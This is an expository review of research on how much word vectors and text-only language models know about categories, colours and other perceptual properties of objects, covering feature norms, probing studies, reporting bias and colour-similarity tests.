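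Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that one attribute shifts a measurement taken from the vectors by half a standard deviation, and that nouns with and without the attribute are equally common. A classifier using only this measurement would be right about 60 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a category brings 16 such attributes, each with its own measurement and independent noise. Adding the measurements together makes the shift 16 times as large but the noise only 4 times as large, because independent errors partly cancel out. The total shift is now two standard deviations, and the classifier is right about 84 per cent of the time.

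To test the idea, the researchers took each property in the norms and counted how many participants had listed it for each noun. They then found the five other properties whose counts correlated most strongly with it and averaged the five correlations. The average was 0.62 for taxonomic properties and 0.32 for attributive ones, so a category does correlate more strongly with other properties than a colour or a size does.

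This idea was already familiar in psychology. In *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) describe a category as a set of features that reliably occur together. On their account, we can tell that a swan is a bird because it has wings and feathers, lays eggs, flies and nests.

The correlations show that categories are bundles of properties in what people write down about things. They don't show the second half of the explanation, that weak traces add up inside a word vector, and Rubinstein and colleagues offer the correlations only as a partial explanation. Their choice of properties also favoured the result. By dropping "has feathers" as a duplicate of "is a bird", they removed from the attributive list the sort of attribute that comes in a bundle. If their explanation is right, "has feathers" would have scored about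 as well as "is a bird". A property's score would then depend on whether it occurs with many others, and only indirectly on whether it names a category.

*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that text can teach a model categories through shared properties. The researchers invented eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, so that things on the same branch shared properties, which also had nonsense names. They then mixed sentences stating these properties into the ordinary training text of several language models. No sentence said which things belonged together. Each model also learned one extra property for one of the things, and the researchers then measured the probability it assigned to that property for the thing's closest relative.

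The models extended the extra property to the close relative more strongly than properties from elsewhere in the tree. When Sobotka and colleagues left the shared properties out of the training text, this preference disappeared. With the shared properties included, a clustering program recovered the whole tree from the internal representations of one model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The effect was weaker in larger models trained on the same amount of text, perhaps because they memorised the separate facts quickly and relied less on categories. The tree was also much simpler than real-world categories, with no exceptions or overlaps.

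A model that generalises like this will do well on properties that members of a category share and badly on those that vary within it. Ravens and swans both have feathers, but ravens are black and swans are white, so you can't tell much about something's colour from knowing that it is a bird. The bundle account may also explain why green was the easiest colour to predict, since many of the green things in a list of concrete nouns are probably vegetables. Rubinstein and colleagues did not test this explanation.

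### Which attributes are hard?

The 2015 paper compared categories with everything else. It proposed comparing physical properties, such as colour and size, with more abstract ones, such as "dangerous" or "cute", only as future work. The low colour scores therefore do not show that text conveys abstract properties and leaves out physical ones.

These results are only weak evidence that word vectors predict abstract attributes better than physical ones. "Is dangerous", the only one of the 13 attributes that clearly can't be seen or heard, had the highest F-score with all four sets of vectors, but its best score was only 0.50. In the version of the test that used correlations, it came first only with the dependency vectors. With the other three sets, the best-predicted attribute was "is large", a physical property.

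An earlier study had sorted attributes more finely. Baroni and Lenci (2008), in *Concepts and properties in word spaces*, took 44 concrete nouns and compared the ten properties that people most often listed for each noun in the McRae norms with the top ten from two text-only models. One was an ordinary compressed counting model, for which they treated a word's ten nearest neighbours as its properties. The other, StruDEL, searched text for phrases that link a noun to another word, such as "tail of the tiger" and "tigers with tails". It favoured words linked to the noun in many different ways, which kept out *year*, a word that appears often beside *tiger* but only in "year of the tiger". Baroni and Lenci then sorted all the properties by type and counted them:

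| | people | nearest neighbours | StruDEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| surface properties (*banana*, yellow) | 57 | 7 | 9 |
| external parts (*truck*, wheel) | 97 | 13 | 16 |
| functions (*scissors*, cut) | 70 | 20 | 61 |
| broader categories (*cat*, animal) | 43 | 16 | 32 |
| other members of the category (*cat*, dog) | 3 | 112 | 13 |
| associated objects (*spoon*, bowl) | 8 | 147 | 43 |
| things people do with it (*banana*, eat) | 5 | 26 | 93 |

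Both models almost completely missed surface properties and parts, which together make up about a third of what people listed. StruDEL nearly matched the human count on functions, although functions are also attributive in the broad sense. For *car*, the top five properties from people included wheels, doors and an engine. StruDEL's were *drive*, *driver*, *park*, *road* and *garage*, which reflect what people do with a car and where they put it, but not what it looks like. The nearest neighbours were *van*, *driver*, *vehicle*, *park* and *motorist*.

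The middle column is weak evidence of what the vectors contain because, as Baroni and Lenci acknowledged, nearest neighbours are a poor way to identify properties. *Yellow* often appears beside *banana* but rarely takes its place in a sentence, so the closest neighbours of *yellow* are other colours. A classifier can find information in a vector that the list of neighbours does not show, so the 2015 test is fairer. StruDEL's low count for surface properties is harder to attribute to its method, since it searched for phrases like "yellow banana" and "the banana is yellow". One reason may be reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what readers already know.

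The human lists aren't a perfect standard either, because the properties people list for a thing depend on how researchers ask. Baroni and Lenci also looked at labels from an online game in which two players saw the same picture and had to type the same word. After they discarded labels unrelated to the noun, about 10 per cent of the rest were surface properties, compared with 13 per cent in the norms and about 2 per cent for each text model. But the game's labels also included many other members of the same category and many associated objects, because those were in the pictures.

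### Hundreds of features

Rubinstein and colleagues had 20 properties, too few to compare many kinds, while Lucy and Gauthier had 775. Lucy and Gauthier used the McRae norms to form their hypotheses, then tested them on the larger CSLB norms, which Devereux and colleagues collected. The CSLB norms cover 638 concepts, each described online by thirty people. The published lists keep any property that at least two of the thirty gave, whereas the McRae norms require five. Lucy and Gauthier removed ambiguous and two-word names, which left 597 nouns, and trained a probe for every property that belonged to at least five of them.

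The researchers compared perceptual features (how things look, sound and feel) with functional and taxonomic features. The median F-score was higher for the functional and taxonomic group. To check whether the difference might be an accident of the particular features in the norms, they used a bootstrap, which redraws the features at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. On a scale from 0 to 100, the middle 95 per cent of the differences ran from 8 to 24 points for GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and from 7 to 21 for word2vec. For GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news, the range was −1 to 16, so the gap might be zero. With those vectors, functional features scored far below perceptual ones, and the group's higher median came only from the taxonomic features.

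Even in the two clear cases, the comparison depends on how one sorts the features. Lucy and Gauthier left out the encyclopedic features, a mixed class that includes "is scary" and "is cold-blooded" as well as general facts, because they couldn't say whether it was perceptual. That class had the lowest median, so counting it as non-perceptual would have shrunk the gap. Their scores also aren't comparable with the 2015 scores. They used held-out nouns to choose each probe's settings, but they don't describe the final F-scores as coming from held-out nouns.

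Results varied widely within each kind of feature, which fits the bundle account better than a simple division between perceptual and other features. The probes did poorly on "is triangular", "is curved" and "is chewy", but well on "has whiskers", "has legs", "has an engine" and "is juicy". Whiskers are as easy to see as curves, but they belong to a recognisable group of animals, while curved things include bananas and boomerangs. The probes also did badly on some category features, such as "is a home" and "is an ingredient", which apply to things that have little else in common.

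When the probes did badly on a noun's features, the noun's similarities to other nouns also tended to differ between the vectors and the norms, though the correlation was modest (0.33). Lucy and Gauthier grouped the nouns into 40 clusters and found that some did much worse than others. The median score was 61 for a cluster of foods, drinks and soft materials (among them bread, jam, glue and moss), 78 for weapons and 82 for books and other printed matter. Because they used the scores to help form the clusters, the clusters look more uniform than they would have otherwise.

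The features that were hard to predict from word2vec vectors were mostly hard to predict from GloVe vectors too. Across all the features, scores from word2vec and the web-text GloVe vectors had a correlation of 0.83, although the two sets came from different algorithms and different text. One explanation is that both rely on co-occurrence, which carries little information about these features. The other is that the norms are incomplete. People list only what comes to mind, so a probe that correctly picks out a yellow thing is marked wrong if too few participants listed yellow. Lucy and Gauthier said they could not separate the two explanations with so few nouns. There is also reason to doubt the scores, because Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) found in *Prediction is not Explanation* that giving every noun in the McRae norms random categories lowered a similar score only from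 0.25 to 0.23.

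## Did the models lack the knowledge, or did the tests miss it?

When Lucy and Gauthier's probes failed on a property such as "is curved", either the word vectors lacked the information or errors in the norms caused correct answers to be scored as wrong. Later researchers tried to find out which by fixing the tests. They faced three problems: people leave true properties out of the norms, many properties belong to very few nouns, and a probe can predict a property correctly from the noun's category alone.

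### What people leave out

*Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) points out that people list teeth for a tiger but don't bother to list them for a cat. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) found in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* that participants in the CSLB norms gave "has a mouth" for only 6 of 152 animals. Studies that use the norms usually count a property as false for every noun whose list lacks it, so a probe for mouths would learn from 146 mislabeled animals.

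Even a probe that ignored the bad labels would get a bad score. If it correctly picked out all 152 animals, its recall would be 1 but its precision would be 6/152, which gives an F-score of 0.08. The problem is milder for teeth. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, counted 67 concepts that could have teeth, and participants had mentioned teeth for 45 of them. A probe that made no mistakes would score 0.80.

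Such omissions lower scores, but they can explain a gap between categories and attributes only if people leave out attributes more often. People leave out categories too. In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) noticed that the CSLB participants had called a falcon a bird but not an animal. Still, "is a bird" and "is a fruit" are among the first things people would write about a robin or a plum, so the categories in the 2015 test probably lost fewer true examples than the attributes.

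Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, tried to measure how much people leave out when they list a concept's features. Fifty people listed features for 786 concepts, averaging about 20 per concept. Language models then judged whether each of some 8,200 of those features was true of each concept, which raised the average to about 700. People mostly list a long neck only for giraffes and swans, but when asked directly, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too.

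The figure of 700 is probably too high. If the models wrongly accepted only 1 per cent of the false features, those errors alone would add about 80 features to each concept. But the longer lists match people's judgements better than the original ones. Suresh and colleagues picked 1,424 questions to which the two sets of lists gave different answers, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. By the original lists, it is more like a geyser. People's answers matched those from the longer lists 86 per cent of the time.

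A probe's prediction can therefore be correct even if the norms don't list it. In *Feature2Vec*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019) trained a program to predict a noun's properties from its GloVe vector. For nouns outside the training set, it recovered 44 per cent of the properties in the CSLB norms. Many of its other predictions were reasonable, and Derby and colleagues noted that predicting a property missing from the norms is not necessarily an error.

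### Small samples and shortcuts

The samples for colours are small. Sommerauer and Fokkens, for example, had only 24 yellow things to test. If a probe finds 12 of them, its recall is 0.50, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A ten-point difference between two rare properties therefore means little, though the gap found in 2015 was much wider and the attributes had the larger samples.

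The category shortcut makes some scores too high. Nearly everything with a beak is a bird, so a probe for "has a beak" can score well by finding the birds, and its success doesn't show that the vectors contain anything about beaks. The shortcut doesn't help with "is yellow", because yellow things don't form a category. The shortcut therefore widens the gap in scores between properties found mostly in one category and properties found across many.

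Sommerauer and Fokkens measured how strong this effect is. For each property in the CSLB norms, they compared the average cosine similarity between the word2vec vectors of its nouns with the F-score of a classifier. Nouns for things with beaks had an average similarity of 0.37, and a small neural network scored 0.87 on them. Nouns for black things had an average similarity of 0.20, and the network scored 0.24. Across the properties, the rank correlation between similarity and F-score was 0.59 for the neural network and 0.52 for logistic regression, so properties shared by similar things tended to be easier to predict, as the bundle account implies.

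### Testing with near misses

A probe can't use the shortcut if the test includes things that belong to the right category but lack the property. Sommerauer and Fokkens therefore collected their own examples for a selection of properties. They began with cases that follow by logic, since a bird must be an animal and food almost certainly has no wheels. But with only such cases, a probe could pass a test on wheels by telling vehicles apart from food. So they also looked for words with vectors close to those of wheeled things, starting from *car*, *sledge* and *ship*, and asked crowd workers whether each thing had wheels, with yes, mostly, possibly and no as the possible answers. They kept only the clear cases and checked disagreements by hand.

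They compared logistic regression and a neural network with a cruder method, which averages the vectors of all the known examples of a property and accepts the words closest to that average. This method can only use overall similarity. If the classifiers succeed where it fails, the vectors probably contain the property itself, and if all the methods fail, the vectors probably lack it.

These are the F-scores, with the always-yes baseline calculated from the numbers of examples.

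| | with / without the property | always yes | overall similarity | logistic regression | neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| is found in seas | 83 / 72 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| is dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| kills | 101 / 69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
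| is made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| is black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| is red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted that vectors would contain properties that affect how a thing interacts with the world, such as being dangerous, but not those that make little difference to it, such as colour. The first five rows fit that prediction, and so do yellow and red. Black and "made of wood" scored much higher than expected, probably because of the category shortcut. Many of the black things were animals, and many of the things not made of wood were animals or food.

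Individual cases suggest that the classifiers learned more than categories. They labelled a rhinoceros as dangerous but a giraffe and a zebra as harmless. They also labelled cocaine as dangerous, although its vector is far from those of the weapons that make up most of the examples. They correctly labelled a unicycle as having wheels and a sled as not having them. When the researchers kept only the examples that crowd workers had judged, which are more balanced across categories, logistic regression's scores for "dangerous", "kills" and "found in seas" fell by only one to three points. The researchers had too few of these judgments to do the same for the colours or for wood.

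Colour and function differ less than the raw scores suggest. "Kills" scores high partly because more than half of its examples are positive. The neural network covered 45 per cent of the distance from the score for always answering yes to a perfect score on "kills" in one run, and 29 per cent in another. It covered 39 per cent for yellow, though that figure could be far off because there were only 24 yellow things, and about 20 per cent for red. It covered around 90 per cent for wheels, seas and cooking, so the vectors clearly contain information about those three. They contain much less about red, and the evidence on yellow is mixed.

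### From small to big

Semantic projection avoids all three problems. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022), people rated every item, so no true property went unlisted. The method involves no training, so it doesn't need many examples. It compares items within one category, such as animals, so recognising the category doesn't help.

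To order animals by size, the method takes the vectors for *large*, *big* and *huge* and the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny*. It subtracts each small word's vector from each big word's vector and averages the nine differences to get a direction from small to big. An animal's predicted size is the dot product of its vector with this direction.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers each. Let *large* be (4, 1), *big* (5, 2) and *huge* (6, 3), and let *small* be (2, 0), *little* (1, −1) and *tiny* (0, −2). The first difference, *large* minus *small*, is (2, 1), and the last, *huge* minus *tiny*, is (6, 5). The average of all nine is (4, 3). Now take four animals:

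| | vector | predicted size |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 1) | 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 7 |
| tiger | (2, 3) | 4 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 17 |
| horse | (5, 0) | 4 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 20 |
| elephant | (6, 4) | 4 × 6 + 3 × 4 = 36 |

The tiger's vector is closer to the mouse's (a distance of 2.2) than to the horse's (4.2), but on the size scale the tiger is close to the horse. A danger scale, from *safe*, *harmless* and *calm* to *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening*, would run in another direction and could put the tiger and the horse far apart.

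When Grand and colleagues used only one end of the scale, such as the average of the vectors for the big words, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.06, compared with 0.47 when they used both ends. The vectors for *big* and *small* presumably share a lot of information unrelated to size, such as that both words are everyday adjectives, and subtracting one vector from the other removes it.

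Grand and colleagues tested nine categories and 17 features on GloVe vectors from 42 billion words of web text. Not every pairing makes sense (nobody rates sports by size), so they chose 56 and dropped four on which people hardly agreed. For each pairing, 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. The researchers checked the correlation between ratings and predictions, and also how often the two put a pair of items in the same order. Both measures were statistically significant for 32 of the 52 pairings:

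| feature | worked for | failed for |
|---|---|---|
| danger | animals, cities, mythological creatures, professions, sports, weather | |
| gender | animals, clothing, first names, mythological creatures, professions, sports | |
| wealth | clothing, first names, professions, sports, US states | |
| intelligence | first names, professions, sports | animals, cities, US states |
| age | clothing, first names | professions |
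| size | animals, mythological creatures | cities, US states |
| temperature | US states, weather | |
| wetness | animals, weather | |
| location (indoors or outdoors) | sports | clothing, professions |
| arousal (how exciting a thing is) | professions | cities, sports |
| valence (how good or bad) | mythological creatures | professions |
| politics | US states | |
| cost | | cities, clothing, US states |
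| religiosity | | cities, US states |
| speed | | animals, sports |
| loudness | | animals |
| weight | | animals |

The method's successes and failures don't match the division between perceptual and abstract features. It ordered animals well by wetness (a correlation of 0.79) and size (0.67), which people can see or feel, and failed on cost for all three categories tested. But it also failed to order animals by weight (0.07), although big animals are usually heavy. Perhaps words like *heavy* and *light* have too many uses that have nothing to do with weight, as in "heavy traffic" and "a light lunch". If so, the failure is due more to the scale than to what the vectors contain.

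A few extreme cases, such as the whale and the mouse, could produce a high correlation on their own. When Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 successful pairings, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. But human raters also agreed less about the remaining items, and the researchers found no sign that the method's correlation with human ratings fell more than the raters' agreement with one another.

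The projections are still much less accurate than people. Over all 52 pairings, the method put 65 per cent of pairs of items in the same order as the raters, where guessing would get 50. Two halves of the raters agreed with each other on 88 per cent. The choice of vectors also matters, since the median correlation was only 0.33 with word2vec. Grand and colleagues didn't test colour, which doesn't vary along a single line.

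### Telling a zebra from a horse

The first of the two papers by Misra and colleagues also tested language models on repaired norms. They filled in the missing properties by hand, then matched each true pairing of noun and property with a false one that used a similar noun. They trained three models of the time to judge sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false, and tested them on properties not used in that training. The F-scores were 0.78 and 0.79, compared with about 0.66 for chance.

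*COMPS* doesn't require this training. It consists of 49,280 minimal pairs (sentences that differ in one respect), such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model passes if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "a robin" than after "a penguin".

For each noun that has a property, Misra and colleagues chose four other nouns that lack it. For the property "has striped patterns" and the noun *zebra*, the four are *horse* (the closest in a family tree of concepts), *deer* (the most properties in common), *giraffe* (the most similar GloVe vector) and *bat* (picked at random). Guessing gets half of the pairs right. A stricter score requires the model to choose *zebra* over all four, which guessing does 6.25 per cent of the time.

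The 22 models they tested were good at rejecting the random nouns and much worse at rejecting the similar ones. The best of them, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, got 53 per cent on the strict score. The best strict scores for each type of property were:

| type of property | example | best strict score |
|---|---|---|
| taxonomic | is a mammal | 71% |
| functional | is used to hit nails | 57% |
| visual | has webbed feet | 50% |
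| encyclopedic | is warm-blooded | 48% |
| other perceptual | makes grunting sounds | 43% |

Misra and colleagues concluded that the gap between perceptual and other properties is smaller than most earlier studies had found. They suggested that the completed norms were the main reason, and that researchers may have underestimated what text-only models know. The models scored nearly the same on visual and encyclopedic properties. But they still scored much higher on categories than on anything else, and lower on the sounds and textures in the last row.

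Models score higher on categories than on attributes, probably in part because of how *COMPS* chooses its wrong answers. If the test is "is a mammal" and the right answer is a walrus, the closest wrong answer has to be a non-mammal, such as the shark in Misra and colleagues' example. If the test is "has striped patterns" and the right answer is a zebra, the closest wrong answer can be another hoofed mammal. The wrong answers for attributes can therefore be more similar to the right answers than those for categories are. A fair comparison would need equal similarity in both cases, which *COMPS* doesn't guarantee.

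*COMPS* also tests whether a model can apply a property to something new. Misra and colleagues invented creatures with names such as *wug* and compared "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" with the same sentences using *penguin* instead of *robin*. The models averaged 69 per cent, slightly better than their 67 per cent on the original sentences about animals, so they weren't just repeating memorised phrases such as "a robin can fly". But a model could still pass by associating *robin* with *fly*, without working out what follows for the wug.

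To rule that out, the researchers put both animals into the same passage. One passage introduces a wug as a robin and then a dax as a penguin, and the model passes if it gives "a wug can fly" a higher probability than "a dax can fly". The average score fell to 47 per cent, which is no better than guessing. When the penguin sentence came first, the average was 59 per cent. The models that predict text from left to right tended to attach the property to whichever creature the passage had mentioned last, and among them this tendency was stronger in larger models. GPT-J scored as much as 26 points below chance. In a smaller sample of sentences, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was also below chance when the distracting sentence came between the relevant sentence and the statement being tested.

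These results reflect how well models reason over a passage more than what they know about robins, since a model can know that robins fly and still lose track of which creature is the robin. How researchers pose the question also matters. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald reported in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024) that adding instructions and worked examples can improve performance on this task, though inconsistently. All the models in *COMPS* are now several generations old, and a current large language model has no trouble remembering which creature is the wug and which is the dax.

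### How much of the gap survives

None of these studies repeats the 2015 test on the same word vectors with completed norms and near misses, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. For a rough estimate, each score can be expressed as a percentage of the distance from chance to a perfect score. In 2015, the dependency vectors covered about 68 per cent of that distance for categories and 21 per cent for attributes, a gap of 47 points. The best models in *COMPS* covered 69 per cent for categories and an average of 46 per cent for the other four types, a gap of 23 points, which is about half as wide.

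Some of the narrowing probably comes from better models rather than from the repairs to the tests, since *COMPS* tested language models and not word vectors. The wrong answers in *COMPS* probably have the opposite effect, because they make results on the categories look better than they should. The two effects may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

The repaired tests do undermine the idea that text conveys abstract properties but not perceptual ones. Size, wetness and having wheels are all perceptual, and word vectors contain information about each of them. The low scores for colour are harder to blame on the tests. Sommerauer and Fokkens checked their examples by hand, and yellow and red still scored lowest of the nine properties in the table. *COMPS* doesn't help explain these scores, because it counts colours together with stripes and webbed feet.

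## How much can be learned about colour and appearance from words alone?

The low scores for colour may be partly due to gaps in the text. Almost everyone knows that bananas are yellow, so people rarely write it down.

### Why "green banana" outnumbers "yellow banana"

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term reporting bias for the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. *Murdered* appeared 2.8 million times and *breathed* 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". In 2006, American motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile as planes, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

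Gordon and Van Durme traced the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. Readers assume that a pencil is yellow and that a man has two legs, so writers mention the blue pencil and the man with one leg. People also write about what interests them, which is why murders and plane crashes get so much space. Writers sometimes mention even a common property because it is interesting. "Brown hair" outnumbers "red hair" in the web text, but only by about three to two, which greatly exaggerates how common red hair is.

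Bananas show how strong the effect can be. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332 per cent more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, or about 4.3 times as frequent. A green banana is unripe, which affects what anyone can do with it, so a writer has a reason to mention the colour. The number of times a phrase appears depends on how many such bananas people write about and on how often they bother to name the colour. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 bananas, of which the remaining 50 are brown:

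| | yellow | green |
|---|---|---|
| bananas that people write about | 850 | 100 |
| share whose colour the writer names | 1% | 37% |
| resulting phrases | 8.5 | 37 |

Only a tenth of these bananas are green, but "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana". A program with only the phrase counts could not distinguish this world from one in which four fifths of bananas are green and writers name every colour equally often. Reweighting the counts with PPMI doesn't solve this, because it corrects for how common the word *green* is in general but not for writers' reasons for using it about bananas.

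Other kinds of sentence contain better evidence. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. It would be strange to write "The tree had no branches" if most trees had none. By the same logic, "green banana" suggests that bananas are usually some other colour, but only to a learner that can work out why the writer included the adjective.

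### Do language models get past the bias?

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated some of these comparisons with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, leading language models of the time. They used published statistics to estimate how often people in the United States do or experience various things, from blinking to being murdered. They then measured how far the models' scores for each verb departed from those frequencies, using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Plain phrase counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so all three models were further from the estimated frequencies than the counts were.

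The averages hide some improvement. The models gave better estimates than the counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. BERT gave far too much weight to dying, perhaps because it had trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which had trained on web pages, gave too much weight to being murdered or arrested.

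Shwartz and Choi also tried to use sentences like "but it didn't break". They tested whether a model could choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and had it score sentences saying that each option, surprisingly, had not happened. This usually made the results worse. One model gave a high score to a sentence saying that a cook had no onions left and that, oddly, the cook's eyes did not water. It associated onions with watering eyes but was insensitive to the *not*, and a model that can't handle negation can't learn much from sentences of this kind.

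For colour, the researchers took Wikipedia sentences in which a colour word describes a noun and had models fill in the missing colour. BERT and RoBERTa were right 49 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the version, and 68 to 70 per cent after further training on 1.2 million such sentences. Always choosing the noun's most frequent colour in those sentences, which for bananas was green, was right 36 per cent of the time. But the correct answers came from the same biased source, so a model that filled in *yellow* was marked wrong if the writer had put *green*.

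Paik and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 basic colours, then turned the ratings into shares that add up to 1. Lemons, for instance, were 73 per cent yellow. A clustering program sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (carrots, spinach), 208 with a few (apples, wine) and 115 that can be almost any colour (shirts, cars).

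As expected, writers of the digitised books named a colour least often for objects that have only one, in 5.6 per cent of mentions, compared with 9.7 per cent for objects with a few colours and 20.3 per cent for those that come in any colour. The colour they named most often was the right one for only 44 per cent of the single-colour objects. Language models did no better when they completed sentences such as "Most bananas are". RoBERTa got 43 per cent right, GPT-2 40 and ALBERT 34. Their rankings of the colours also correlated more closely with the phrase counts (0.63 on average) than with the human ratings (about 0.4).

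Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models trained only on text. They expected the models to do worst on single-colour objects, because writers have the least reason to mention those objects' colours. The models' average correlation with human ratings was lowest for that group, at 0.40, against 0.42 and 0.43 for the other two, but with this many objects, a gap that small could easily arise by chance. There is much stronger evidence that the models' colour associations reflected the text than that the models did worst on objects with the most obvious colours.

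The conclusion about text-only training did not last long. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same 521 objects to much larger models, using a sentence of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color". They tried it without any examples and with five worked examples in front. These are the percentages of single-colour objects for which each model ranked the right colour first:

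| | parameters | no examples | five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| phrase counts | | 44 | |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 40 | 54 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71 | 82 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 35 | 53 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44 | 73 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53 | 81 |

Accuracy rose with size in both families. When the smallest PaLM had five examples, its colour rankings across all 521 objects correlated more closely with the phrase counts (0.62) than with human ratings (0.53). The largest PaLM's rankings had a correlation of 0.60 with the phrase counts and 0.66 with human ratings. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of its errors on single-colour objects and judged only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake. The others came from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was made.

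The larger models evidently learned information that the phrase counts lack, but Liu and colleagues could not tell where it came from. The counts cover only phrases of two or three words, and a longer passage may state that ripe bananas are yellow. A model may also learn what *most* means and give less weight to colours mentioned without it. If the models were recalling longer passages, they overcame the bias by memorising more text, not by reasoning about why writers mention colours. In either case, the text contained the information needed to learn the colours.

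Models have kept improving. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) note that a text-only version of GPT-4 gives *brown* as the colour of aardvarks and *pink* as the colour of axolotls. They also cite work by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) in which less powerful models still gave *green* as the colour of a banana. Reporting bias is therefore an obstacle for a model that learns mainly from neighbouring words, but a large enough language model can overcome it for the typical colours of common things.

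### How colours relate to one another

Someone could know that bananas are yellow without knowing that yellow is more like orange than like blue. Text conveys these two kinds of knowledge differently. A model can learn that orange resembles yellow even if no writer says so, provided that people use the two words in similar ways.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares colour words in text-only models with CIELAB, a map of how colours look to people. CIELAB gives each colour three coordinates: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours on the map is meant to match how different they look. In an existing dataset, 51 Americans had each named 330 colour samples. The researchers took the 18 most common names and placed each at the average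 position of the samples given that name.

They then calculated how similar each pair of the 18 colours is on the map, using the formula exp(−0.001 × d²), where d is the distance between the two colours. The similarity is 0.67 at a distance of 20, 0.08 at 50, and practically zero at 100. The formula reflects the idea that once two colours are far enough apart to look different, moving them further apart changes nothing. For the models, they put each colour word into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", averaged the model's representations of the word, and calculated the similarity of each pair from those averages.

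There are 153 pairs of colours, so each source gives a list of 153 similarities. The researchers compared the lists with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how often two lists put two entries in the same order. The best layer of BERT scored 0.24, which means it agreed with the map about which of two colour pairs was more alike roughly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlations were no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours' positions on the map, so the match is weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

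Language models scored barely higher on this measure than older methods. Word vectors from fastText, a relative of word2vec, scored 0.23, and a table of co-occurrence counts with a three-word window scored 0.17. The researchers could also pick the best of each language model's many layers, which favoured these models. BERT's average across layers was 0.19. Much of what the language models captured about colour similarity was therefore available from word statistics alone.

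A second test gave much higher scores but is weaker evidence. The researchers represented each of the 330 samples by averaging the vectors of the names people had given it. If 40 people called a sample *green* and 11 called it *blue*, its vector mixed the two in those proportions. They then trained a linear model to predict a sample's position on the map from its vector, and tested it on samples left out of the training. After they subtracted the score from a control test with shuffled positions, the language models' vectors accounted for up to 78 per cent of the variation, and the co-occurrence tables' vectors for 70 to 72 per cent.

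But the mixtures already contain information about what people saw. A sample that 40 people call *green* and 11 call *blue* is probably a bluish green, and with only 18 names, a linear model can be used to estimate its colour from the proportions. This would work even if the vectors for the names were random, as long as they pointed in different enough directions. The shuffled control doesn't reveal this problem, because shuffling also destroys the link between the proportions and the positions. The 78 per cent therefore reflects the naming data as well as anything the models learned, so the looser match in the first test is a better guide to what came from text.

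Abdou and colleagues also examined why some colour words matched the map better than others. Warm colours such as yellow, orange and red generally did better than blue and green. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, like the *red* in "Red Army" or the *black* in "Black Death", did worse, presumably because the phrases have little to do with how anything looks. Words often used as adjectives before a noun did better. Sentences of the form "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference, although one might have expected them to help most.

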